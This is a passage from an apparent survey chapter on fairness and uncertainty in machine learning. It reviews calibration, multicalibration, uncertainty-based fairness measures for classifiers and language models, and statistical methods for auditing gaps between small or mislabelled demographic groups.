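The lower limit applies when the model is certain about most people and fifty-fifty about the rest, and the upper limit applies when it is equally unsure about everyone. If a calibrated model has a 5% error rate in two groups, its uncertainty for each must lie between 0.05 and 0.095, so one group's uncertainty can be at most 1.9 times the other's. The proof therefore still holds for calibrated models, but only a miscalibrated model can produce a ratio of 4.68.

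### Criminal records, incomes and depression

Kuzucu and colleagues used COMPAS records of 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. The network was less certain about the Black defendants, even though there were more of them, with an epistemic ratio of 1.55 and an aleatoric ratio of 1.46. Kuzucu and colleagues conclude that the number of cases can be misleading about whether a group has enough data. They attribute the greater uncertainty to an imbalance between people who reoffended and people who did not. But the Black group was the more balanced of the two, since 52% of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

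Miscalibration better explains at least the aleatoric ratio. The network was wrong about 30% of Black defendants and 32% of white defendants, so a calibrated model would have average uncertainties of at least 0.30 and 0.32. The actual averages were 0.23 and 0.16, so the network was overconfident about both groups, and more so about white defendants. With the same error rates, a model calibrated within both groups could not have a ratio above 1.31. Kuzucu and colleagues plot the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on COMPAS, but they treat the ratio as a clue to noise in the data.

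On the Adult dataset, the aleatoric ratio between women and men was 1.00, which counts as perfectly fair. But the network was wrong about 13% of women and 27% of men. The uncertainties matched because the network was more than 99% sure about nearly everyone. The epistemic ratios were 151 for race and 521 for gender, but each comes from dividing one tiny number by another. The published total uncertainties are also smaller than their aleatoric parts, so some of these figures must be wrong.

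The measure was more useful on a dataset of 961 YouTube videos used to detect depression. The dataset's creators had cut long videos to about ten minutes, which removed more material from women's videos because they were longer. A model that used only the sound was 63% accurate for women and 75% for men, and its aleatoric uncertainty was 1.32 times as high for women. The lost material may explain the higher uncertainty. However, when the model used both sound and images, the ratio was 1.00 even though accuracy was 59% for women and 73% for men.

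### Should uncertainty be equal?

Even with perfect estimates, equal uncertainty can be the wrong goal. Suppose that in both group A and group B, half the people have a high risk of a disease and half have a low risk. A test separates them well in group A, where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but less well in group B, where they are 0.7 and 0.3. The table uses $p(1-p)$ to measure uncertainty.

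| Probabilities the model reports | Uncertainty in A | Uncertainty in B | Ratio of B to A | Calibrated within groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.09 | 0.21 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 0.7 and 0.3 for both groups | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | No, underconfident about A |
| 0.9 and 0.1 for both groups | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | No, overconfident about B |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |

Only the first model gives doctors the best available information, and it is the only one that fails the test of equal uncertainty. With a threshold of 50%, all three models lead to the same decisions and misclassify 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Equalising the uncertainty therefore helps nobody in group B, and the third model could harm them because doctors would trust its predictions too much.

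A difference in base rates has a similar effect. If a disease affects 10% of one group and 40% of another and nothing else is known, even the best possible model has an uncertainty, measured as variance, of 0.09 for the first group and 0.24 for the second. Variance can also mislead as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because in most neural networks the same small change in the weights moves a probability near 50% further than one near 0% or 100%. A group with more probabilities near 50% can therefore appear to lack data when it doesn't.

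Kuzucu and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They recommend using their measure alongside error rates to find possible sources of bias, and warn that forcing a model's uncertainties to be equal would not change the underlying noise or lack of data. They also found that network size affected the estimates but not which group had the higher uncertainty. The ratio is worth computing as a diagnostic if the developer first checks that the model is calibrated within each group. In the example above, a hospital would correctly conclude from the ratio of 2.3 that it needs a better test for group B.

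### Equally accurate uncertainty

A rival view is that a model's uncertainty should be equally accurate for every group, even if it is higher for some. The simplest version is calibration within groups, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defend in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* with a weather example. A forecaster predicts a year ahead that each of ten days has an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B.

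The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and equally certain, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 in both cities. But if the forecaster had to say "rain" or "no rain", every sunny day in A would be a false positive and every rainy day in B a false negative. The mayor of A might complain that her sunny days got worse forecasts than B's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates don't necessarily indicate discrimination, because nobody could have identified those days in advance.

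Calibration within large groups is still a weak protection. A lender could satisfy it by giving everyone in a disadvantaged group the group's average score, and then reject reliable borrowers it could have identified from their files. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore propose multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and need not be defined by race or sex. The collection could include every group defined by four features, such as women under 30 who rent their homes and have one credit card.

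For a tolerance $\alpha$, the requirement is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid i\in S,\; x_i=v\,]-v\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every group $S$ in the collection and every predicted probability $v$, where $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$ and $p^*_i$ is her true probability. The full definition allows exceptions for a share $\alpha$ of each group.

### How multicalibration works

The algorithm repeatedly searches for a group whose members all have the same prediction but whose average outcome clearly differs from it, and shifts their predictions by the difference. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 1,000 minority applicants a 0.6 probability of repaying, and 600 of them would repay. The model is calibrated for the minority as a whole, and the bank refuses all 1,000 because its threshold is 0.8. But 300 of them have always paid their rent on time, and 270 of those 300 would repay their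 loans.

The algorithm finds this group and raises the predictions for its members from 0.6 to 0.9. Of the other 700 applicants, 330 would repay, so the algorithm lowers their predictions to 0.47. The bank now lends to the 300 reliable tenants, and the model's mean squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall, so the process must end after a limited number of steps.

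Because corrections of this kind improve accuracy, multicalibration conflicts less with accuracy than many other fairness requirements do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any model can be made multicalibrated without raising its mean squared error by more than $6\alpha$. They also proved an upper bound on the amount of data the algorithm needs. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is also proportional to $1/\alpha^{5.5}$, so halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies it by about 45. At a tolerance of 0.01, $1/\alpha^{5.5}$ is 100 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, so a developer has to test the method to find out how well it works on a dataset of ordinary size.

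Multicalibration cannot correct wrong labels, and it offers little protection to a group with few cases or uninformative records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and accept that a society may have good reasons to equalise error rates, such as compensating for past discrimination. They think equalising them would be wrong in a test for Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company should look for differences in risk among its Ashkenazi customers, but it should not lower its estimates for them to equalise false positives.

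A group can be worse off even when the model's uncertainty is accurate, as happened to the group with the noisier test in the earlier hiring example. Calibration prevents a model from misrepresenting what the data contain about a group, but it doesn't make the data equally informative about each group.

### Which uncertainty estimates are reliable?

In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested how well different methods estimate uncertainty on ten datasets common in fairness research. They required that estimates barely change when a developer slightly adjusts the training settings and that estimates match how much outcomes actually vary.

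For yes/no predictions, the simplest method did best overall. It trains one model to predict a probability $p$ and uses $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the uncertainty. Three more complex methods, including one based on the self-consistency measure of Cooper and colleagues, train many models and measure how often their predictions disagree. On COMPAS, the simple method had a log-likelihood loss of 0.6, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for the others. This loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. When Rosenblatt and Witter changed the complexity of the models, the estimates based on self-consistency also varied much more than those of the simple method.

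Rosenblatt and Witter's comparison favours the simple method, which was trained to minimise the same loss they used to judge it. Disagreement between models is also not meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, like Ana's in the earlier loan example. The results are a good reason not to measure total uncertainty by disagreement, but they don't rule out using it to find arbitrary decisions.

Rosenblatt and Witter also let models withhold their most uncertain predictions. On census income data, the simple method withheld 17% of predictions and reduced the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions barely changed, rising from 18 to 19 percentage points.

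Rosenblatt and Witter propose a version of demographic parity that accounts for uncertainty in models that predict a number, such as a grade. They replace each prediction with a bell curve, which is wider if the model is less certain, then combine the curves within each group and compare the groups. The gap between groups ranges from 0 if their combined curves are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

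| Dataset | Gap in plain predictions | Gap after including uncertainty | Gap in actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Crime in communities | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Twins | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Rosenblatt and Witter describe the smaller gaps as an improvement in fairness achieved without any special fairness method. But wide enough curves would make any two groups look alike, so a model can do well on this measure by making very uncertain predictions for everyone. Curves that matched the real spread of outcomes would also have reproduced the gap in actual outcomes, but the measured gap was smaller than the real one on all five datasets of this type. Anyone who uses the model's plain predictions still gets the original gap.

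### Fairness methods can make uncertainty less useful

Doctors need a model's uncertainty to indicate when it may be wrong, and it should do this equally well for all patients. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) tested this by removing a model's most uncertain predictions and comparing its performance across groups on the rest. If uncertainty indicates mistakes equally well for each group, the performance gap between groups should shrink as more predictions are removed. A growing gap means the model is confidently wrong more often about one group.

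One study compared an ordinary model with two meant to be fairer. One used equal numbers of images from each group, and the other, GroupDRO, gave more weight to the group with the larger errors. The study tested all three on skin lesions, brain scans and the prediction of two clinical scores for Alzheimer's disease.

With skin lesions, the ordinary model was less accurate for one age group, but the gap shrank among its more confident predictions. Balancing the data reduced the initial gap but also lowered accuracy for patients both under and over 60. The gap then grew among the confident predictions, which are the ones doctors are most likely to trust. The same thing happened with both Alzheimer's scores. GroupDRO made smaller errors on the Alzheimer's scores, and its gap shrank as confidence rose, but it wasn't reliably better on the other tasks.

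Some of the damage may come from how Mehta and colleagues balanced the data, which was by discarding cases from the larger group. This cut the training data from 198 to 60 brain scans and from 603 to 326 Alzheimer's scans. Adding cases from the smaller group might have worked better. For the brain scans and Alzheimer's scores, they also chose groups known to have a performance gap, and the brain-scan groups differed in tumour size rather than in any demographic feature. Still, a hospital that checked only the overall gap would have missed the problem.

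### Confidence and stereotypes in language models

Language models can also be more confident about one group than another. If a sentence says that a physician praised a nurse for "her" quick response, a model should link "her" to the nurse, and it should do so with the same confidence if the word is "his". *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces UCerF, a measure that compares a model's confidence between the two sentences in such a pair.

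They first convert a model's uncertainty about the two possible people into a certainty $c$ between 0 (fifty-fifty) and 1 (completely sure). Each answer then gets a score $D$, which is $c$ if the answer is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. For a pair of sentences $A$ and $B$ that differ only in the pronoun,

$$\text{UCerF}=1-\tfrac12\,|D_A-D_B|,$$

and the model's overall score is the average over all pairs. A score of 1 means that the pronoun makes no difference.

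One test sentence had a physician complimenting a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness. With "her", the model Falcon-40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83% and "physician" 2%. With "his", it gave "nurse" 39% and "physician" 37%. The model favored the right answer, "nurse", both times, so equalized odds would show no difference. But $D$ was 0.90 with "her" and 0 with "his", which gives a UCerF of only 0.55. This matters because chatbots often pick their words at random according to these probabilities, so a nearly even split will often produce the wrong answer.

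Wang and colleagues tested ten open models on 31,756 sentences, which another language model had written and people had checked. These are three of the results for sentences with a clear answer:

| Model | Accuracy | UCerF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 65% (lowest) | 0.82 (highest) |
| Llama-3-70B | 86% (highest) | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 0.68 (lowest) |

Mistral-7B was accurate but often made wrong predictions with high confidence when a sentence went against a stereotype. Pythia-1B, the least accurate model, scored as the fairest because its predictions were uncertain for so many sentences. Wang and colleagues criticise Kuzucu and colleagues' measure for ignoring whether predictions are correct, but their own measure also gives a perfect score to a model that is fifty-fifty on every prediction. They recommend considering their measure alongside accuracy.

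The measure has a more serious problem with sentences that have no right answer. The published formula sets $D$ to $c$ for these sentences, whichever person the model chooses. A model that always took "he" to be the physician and "she" to be the nurse, with equal confidence, would therefore get a perfect score. The published results don't seem to follow this formula. Given how certain Mistral-7B was about one set of ambiguous sentences, its score under the formula could not have been below 0.82, but the paper reports 0.75. This makes the scores for ambiguous sentences hard to interpret.

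In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured calibration instead. They computed the expected calibration error separately for sentences in which a model preferred a male pronoun and those in which it preferred a female one, then averaged the two into a figure called Gender-ECE. The separate errors show the gap better than their average, which is 0.15 whether both errors are 0.15 or one is 0 and the other 0.30. For Falcon3-7B, the error was 0.08 for male pronouns and 0.22 for female ones on one dataset, but 0.16 and 0.14 on another.

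A low error is also not clearly good here, because Sabir and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it agreed with human judgments of which pronoun fits the stereotype. A model that gives "he" a probability of 80% is well calibrated if people see a male stereotype in 80% of such sentences. The measure shows how closely a model's confidence follows stereotypes, and a model can score worse for departing from them.

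### The same patient with one more sentence

If a model is less certain about one group of real people, the reason may be that their cases are harder. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) avoided most of this problem by giving language models the same medical exam questions with and without one extra sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. They tested nine models on 2,364 questions, asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were.

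| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 points | −7.2 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |

Accuracy dropped more for homosexual patients than for heterosexual patients, whose smaller drop suggests that any irrelevant sentence can distract a model a little. The models' confidence did not always fall with their accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence fell by only 0.1 points, so a hospital that referred low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught few of the extra mistakes.

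Testoni and Calixto also report that the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated confidence, got 32% worse for OpenBioLLM-70B and 6% worse for GPT-5.1. They describe this as a loss of calibration, but the Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes. In their clearest example, from a test without multiple-choice answers, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the patient was also described as homosexual, the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case suggested HIV.

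Testoni and Calixto note that in a few questions, sexual orientation may be linked to the likelihood of a disease. In the rest, both versions describe the same medical problem, so a difference in noise or case difficulty can't justify a change in confidence. Such a change is therefore much stronger evidence of unfairness than a ratio between two groups' average uncertainties.

### When calibration is not enough

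A model can be calibrated for two groups and still have confidence scores that are much more useful for one than the other. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open language models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages. Uninformative confidence would give 50%.

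Models also answered only about half as many questions correctly in the African languages, and confidence is less informative on hard questions in any language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was equal, the gap in how informative confidence was nearly disappeared. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. But the models still made more mistakes on those questions in the African languages, so he could not tell whether their confidence was worse or the questions were harder for the models. He recommends reporting both the raw gap and one adjusted for difficulty.

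Either way, the effect on people who rely on these models is large. Suppose a service lets a model answer only the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. To keep the error rate as low as in English, the model could answer only 7.6% of the questions in African languages. Grimbly then recalibrated the models separately for each language, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05. This did not increase the share of questions the models could answer at that error rate, because recalibration changed the stated probabilities but not how the answers ranked by confidence. If every correct answer had ranked above every wrong one, the models could have answered 51%.

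## How certain can an auditor be that a classifier is unfair?

Uncertainty about a prediction for one person is different from uncertainty about the gap in error rates between groups. If a bank's model gives every applicant a 0.5 probability of repaying, each prediction is as uncertain as it can be, but an auditor with records of a million borrowers can still measure each group's error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. An auditor with records of only a few members of one group can't measure that group's error rate precisely, even if the model gives everyone a probability close to 0 or 1.

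### A ten-point gap that may be nothing

Suppose an auditor checks how often a model accepts people who would repay, which is its true positive rate. It accepts 820 of 1,000 such people in group A and 18 of 25 in group B, so the rates are 82% and 72%. A different 25 people would have given a different rate. The standard error of the gap measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample:

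$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A}+\frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{1000}+\frac{0.72\times 0.28}{25}}\approx 0.091,$$

where $r$ is a group's rate and $n$ is the number of people behind it. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
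|---|---|---|
| Group A | 82% | 80% to 84% |
| Group B | 72% | 54% to 90% |
| Gap | 10 points | −8 to 28 points |

The gap may be anywhere from 8 points in group B's favour to 28 points against it, so the model may also treat the groups equally. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 25 people in group B, so more records from group A would barely help. If the two rates stayed the same, the auditor would need 83 people from group B before the interval excluded zero. Only people with the positive outcome count towards a true positive rate, so for a disease that affects 1% of patients, the auditor would need records from about 8,300 group B patients to find 83 cases.

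### Crossed groups and the four-fifths rule

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines race, sex and age. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) divides the COMPAS data into 36 combinations of six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes. Some combinations had no members. On the Adult dataset, one combination had two people in the test data.

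Many auditors ignore group size and apply a fixed cut-off. The best known is the American four-fifths rule for employment, which flags a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. (Ferrara and colleagues describe it as a difference of 20 points, but that is another test. Selecting 10% of one group and 6% of another gives a difference of only 4 points and a ratio of 0.6.)

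Suppose a model selects 20% of the best-treated group. The table shows how often the rule gives the wrong answer about another group.

| People in the group | Flagged when its true rate is also 20% | Passed when its true rate is only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 26% |
| 25 | 23% | 24% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | almost 0 |

For small groups, the rule often raises false alarms and often misses a model that selects them at half the rate of other groups. Ferrara and colleagues saw similar instability when they randomly split COMPAS into training and test data 20 times. A fixed cut-off of 10 points flagged one small group in about half of the splits. On Adult, the same cut-off missed a large group whose gap was below 10 points but too consistent to be chance.

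### A test that adapts to group size

In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara argues that auditors should replace such comparisons with hypothesis tests. The first test he includes is the 2025 method, which checks whether a group's selection rate differs from everyone else's by more than chance would explain.

The method first counts the selected and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which builds a confidence interval like the one above and reports a violation if the interval excludes zero. The Wald test fails in very small groups. If a model rejects both members of a group of two, $r(1-r)$ is zero, so the formula gives no uncertainty for the group's true selection rate.

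For smaller counts the method therefore uses a Bayesian test. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the rates before seeing the data, which here amounts to adding one imaginary selected person and one imaginary rejected person to each group. The plausible values of a group's selection rate then follow the distribution

$$r \mid \text{data} \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(1+\text{selected},\; 1+\text{rejected}).$$

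The auditor draws many pairs of rates, one from each group's distribution, computes the gap for each pair and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. If zero lies outside that range, the auditor reports a violation. For the true positive rates in the example above, the range is about −4 to 30 points.

Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on the Adult dataset. The figures are 95% intervals for the gap in percentage points, and negative values mean the model predicts a high income less often for the group.

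| Group | People | Wald | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the group of two, the Wald interval is far too narrow. The bootstrap, which resamples the existing data many times, gave the same interval, because resampling two identical results never produces a different one. The Bayesian range reflects the uncertainty better but depends heavily on the prior, since half of the people it counts are imaginary ones added by the prior. A prior based on the training data changed the range to between −24.0 and 1.4 points.

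The test also shows when a group is too small for any conclusion. If a model rejects half of all applicants, the test reports a disadvantage for a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the model rejects 90% of applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. At a 98% rejection rate, the same calculation requires 182 members, all rejected, so rare and valuable opportunities are the hardest to audit.

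Testing many groups also increases the risk of false alarms. The race, age and sex categories in COMPAS, together with all their combinations, make 83 groups, including the empty ones. The method tests each at the same 5% level, so even a perfectly fair model could produce about four false alarms. A stricter level would reduce these but make harm to small groups even harder to detect.

A statistically significant gap can be small or justified. With a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 points can be significant, so the size of the interval matters more than whether the gap is significant. The gap may also come from a feature relevant to the decision. Another method in Ferrara's thesis tests whether a ranking still depends on people's group after accounting for such features.

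### Does a model meet the fairness target it was trained for?

Developers often train a model to keep unfairness below a limit and then report that it complies. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, found that this can be misleading. They studied regression models that separate sensitive features, such as race and sex, from the part of the other features that is uncorrelated with them. For a numerical outcome, unfairness is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from the sensitive features:

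$$R_S^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S^{\top}\alpha)}{\operatorname{Var}(S^{\top}\alpha)+\operatorname{Var}(U^{\top}\beta)}\le r,$$

where $S$ contains the sensitive features, $U$ the remaining part of the others, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ their weights, and $r$ the limit. For yes/no outcomes they used a similar measure based on how well the model fits.

An auditor can estimate the uncertainty in a classifier's measured unfairness with a nested bootstrap or a Bayesian model. The nested bootstrap draws a random sample of the data, splits it into training and validation parts, retrains the classifier on resamples of the training part and measures unfairness on the validation part. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether a training procedure usually produces compliant classifiers. The Bayesian model estimates the plausible range of unfairness given the available data, which suits an analyst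 judging one classifier.

In simulations, more than half of the Bayesian estimates were above the target, and some exceeded it by 50%. The spread grew when the sensitive features were more closely correlated with the other features. On real data, developers could control unfairness more precisely for some datasets than for others. Among 20,800 law students, models trained for neighbouring targets were clearly different. Among 5,855 defendants in COMPAS, the intervals for models with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, and the spread around strict targets was too wide for those targets to be effective.

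Panero and colleagues recommend aiming below the required limit. If the limit is 0.10 and the achieved level varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.02, a developer who aims for 0.10 will exceed the limit about half the time. Aiming for 0.067 reduces this to about 5%. They also warn against tightening the limit until the effects of race or sex are no longer significant, because stricter enforcement can shrink the intervals as fast as the effects, so the effects can remain significant even as they get smaller.

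They say the choice of fairness definition also changes the uncertainty, but in their experiments they varied only how strongly they enforced fairness. The accuracy of their intervals also depended on the bootstrap method. In simulations with numerical outcomes, the standard bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the right value only 89% to 94% of the time, and a more elaborate version did better. The standard version did better with yes/no outcomes.

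### How likely is harm, and how bad would it be?

Risk science describes a risk by how severe and how uncertain its consequences are. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that fairness research usually covers only severity. Of 28 published evaluations of hiring tools, 21 gave no estimate of variability.

In one experiment, language models ranked equally qualified résumés that differed in the candidate's name. A reanalysis compared how often one of the models, GritLM, placed Black and white men in the top 50, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher. The average ratio was 0.763, with a confidence interval from 0.759 to 0.768. But the ratio for individual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 1, so the average, though precise, is of little use for predicting what happens to applicants for a particular job.

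The ratio was below a cut-off of 0.8 in 55% of rankings, but below 0.666, a cut-off Wilson and colleagues derived from a significance test, in only 21%. Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the choice of cut-off mattered far more than sampling error. Wilson and colleagues treat the disagreement between cut-offs as epistemic uncertainty, since no evidence shows which one better identifies harm, and put the chance of harm between 20% and 57%.

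Chance alone would also trigger the two cut-offs at different rates. If someone drew 50 people at random from two groups of 40, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, but below 0.666 only about 1% of the time. The 21% figure, although lower, may therefore be the clearer evidence of discrimination.

### When the recorded groups are wrong

Noise in features and outcomes can make a model unfair, whereas errors in people's recorded group distort the audit itself. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, showed that some of these errors are easy to correct. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the people recorded in group A really belong to group B, and a share $\beta$ of those recorded in B belong to A. If the errors are unrelated to people's features and outcomes, each recorded group is a simple mixture of the true ones, and

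$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap}.$$

Suppose a bank approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, but 10% of the people recorded as A belong to B ($\alpha=0.1$) and 20% of those recorded as B belong to A ($\beta=0.2$). The recorded approval rates are then 78% and 64%, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. Dividing it by $1-\alpha-\beta=0.7$ recovers the true gap but also widens the confidence interval by 43%. A developer who wants a true gap below 10 points can require a measured gap below 7. When Lamy and colleagues randomly changed 15% of the race labels in the COMPAS dataset, training with this adjustment kept the true gap close to the chosen limit with a small loss of accuracy. Without the adjustment, the true gap clearly exceeded the limit.

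Ratios do not shrink by the same factor. In the bank example, the true ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the recorded ratio is 0.82, which passes. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) presents a training method that handles ratios by redesigning the fairness constraint to account for noisy group labels.

### When the gap cannot be known

The correction fails if errors are related to outcomes, which is likely when auditors have to guess people's demographic group. American lenders are generally not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. A US regulator did this in a case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

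Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain how such estimates go wrong with an example of two neighbourhoods:

| | Group A | Group B | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 49 of 70 approved | 24 of 30 approved | 73 of 100 |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 6 of 30 approved | 21 of 70 approved | 27 of 100 |

The true approval rates are 55% for group A and 45% for group B, a gap of 10 points. An auditor who knows only each person's neighbourhood and its make-up might assign everyone to the local majority group, which gives an estimated gap of 46 points. If she instead counts each person in the richer neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B, and the reverse in the poorer one, the estimated gap is 18 points.

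On about 17 million real mortgage applications, assigning each person to one group overstated racial gaps, while weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Weighting understates the gap, and so can hide discrimination, when lenders favour the advantaged group within each neighbourhood. It overstates the gap when lenders favour the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, as in the example.

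In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that no method can determine the exact gap from these data unless strong conditions hold, because the data are compatible with a range of gaps. In the neighbourhood example, group A could have received anywhere from 43 to 97 of the 100 approvals, so the gap could range from 14 points in favour of B to 94 in favour of A. More applicants of the same kind would not narrow this range.

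Better clues about people's group, or justified assumptions about how lenders behave, can narrow the range of possible gaps. In an extreme case, where a bank approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the gap must be exactly 40 points. Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range. If it excludes zero, an auditor can conclude, subject to the usual sampling error, that a gap exists without knowing anyone's group.

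### Training with guessed groups

Enforcing fairness between guessed groups can leave a gap between the real ones. Suppose a bank guesses each applicant's group from their neighbourhood and must approve half of the applicants in each neighbourhood. If it approves group A at a rate 20 points higher than group B within each neighbourhood, it meets that requirement, but the overall gap between the groups is 17 points.

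Enforcing fairness between guessed demographic groups can also improve fairness between the real ones, as it did in 2018 experiments by Gupta and colleagues. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) describes that result and adds that developers usually have to give up more accuracy for the same fairness when they use guessed groups.

Their remedy is to enforce fairness mainly on people whose group is easy to predict. They train a neural network to predict group membership from the 20% of records that include it. The network makes repeated predictions for each person with random parts switched off, and the entropy of the averaged prediction measures its uncertainty. One version trains the final classifier only on people whose group the network predicts with low uncertainty. Another keeps everyone but gives less weight to the less certain cases.

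| Training method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap in positive predictions | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 85.1% | 17.1 points | 68.1% | 28.5 points |
| True groups | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
| Guessed groups, everyone | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| Guessed groups, certain cases only | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 |
| Guessed groups, weighted by certainty | 84.6% | 3.2 | 67.2% | 2.7 |

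On Adult, using only the certain cases made no clear difference compared with using everyone, because any difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On COMPAS, it improved accuracy but widened the gap. Weighting did better on COMPAS, with higher accuracy and a smaller gap in positive predictions, though its equalized-odds gap was about the same as when using everyone's guessed group.

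Kenfack and colleagues argue that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to infer. Their comparison of datasets only partly supports this. Group membership was harder to predict in COMPAS than in Adult, yet the unconstrained model had a larger gap between groups on COMPAS. And a person whose group is hard to guess, such as a Black resident of a mostly white area, may still have less informative records or face a lender who knows her race.

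### Does demanding proof leave small groups unprotected?

If auditors act only on statistically significant gaps, real harm to a small group can continue for years. In the opening example, suppose the true gap is ten points. With 25 people from group B, a standard test would detect it only about one time in five. A developer could then cite the test's failure to detect a gap as evidence that the classifier is fair.

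Ferrara and colleagues reply that their test keeps auditors from mistaking random variation in small groups for discrimination, and shows how much data an audit of each group needs. They urge auditors to publish every measure they test and not to use an interval on its own to justify deployment. This advice helps only if organisations keep investigating after an inconclusive result. They could pool records from several years or hospitals, or change only the group mentioned in a case and compare the model's answers, as Testoni and Calixto did with medical questions. This comparison doesn't need a large sample of patients from the group, but it misses unfairness that comes from differences in real records.

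A stronger reply is to shift the burden of proof from the auditor to the developer. Panero and colleagues' advice to aim below the limit is a step towards this, since it makes a developer account for the chance of exceeding the limit. A regulator could go further and require evidence that the gap is below, say, ten points. The model in the example would fail, because its gap could be as large as 28 points.

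This rule also has a drawback, because a fair model can fail the test when a group is small. Even if a model accepted 82% of reliable borrowers in both groups, the developer would need about 100 reliable borrowers from group B for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. With only two people in a group, an auditor cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one using outcomes alone. Who bears the burden of proof should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Requiring proof of fairness makes most sense where a wrong refusal does serious harm and the developer can collect more data. It makes less sense if the likely response is to withdraw a useful service from the group.

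## What should be done with the people a model is unsure about?

Anyone who acts on a model's probabilities needs a rule for turning them into decisions. The standard rule of decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \sum_y L(a\mid y)\,p(y\mid x),$$

where $L(a\mid y)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that outcome for a person with features $x$.

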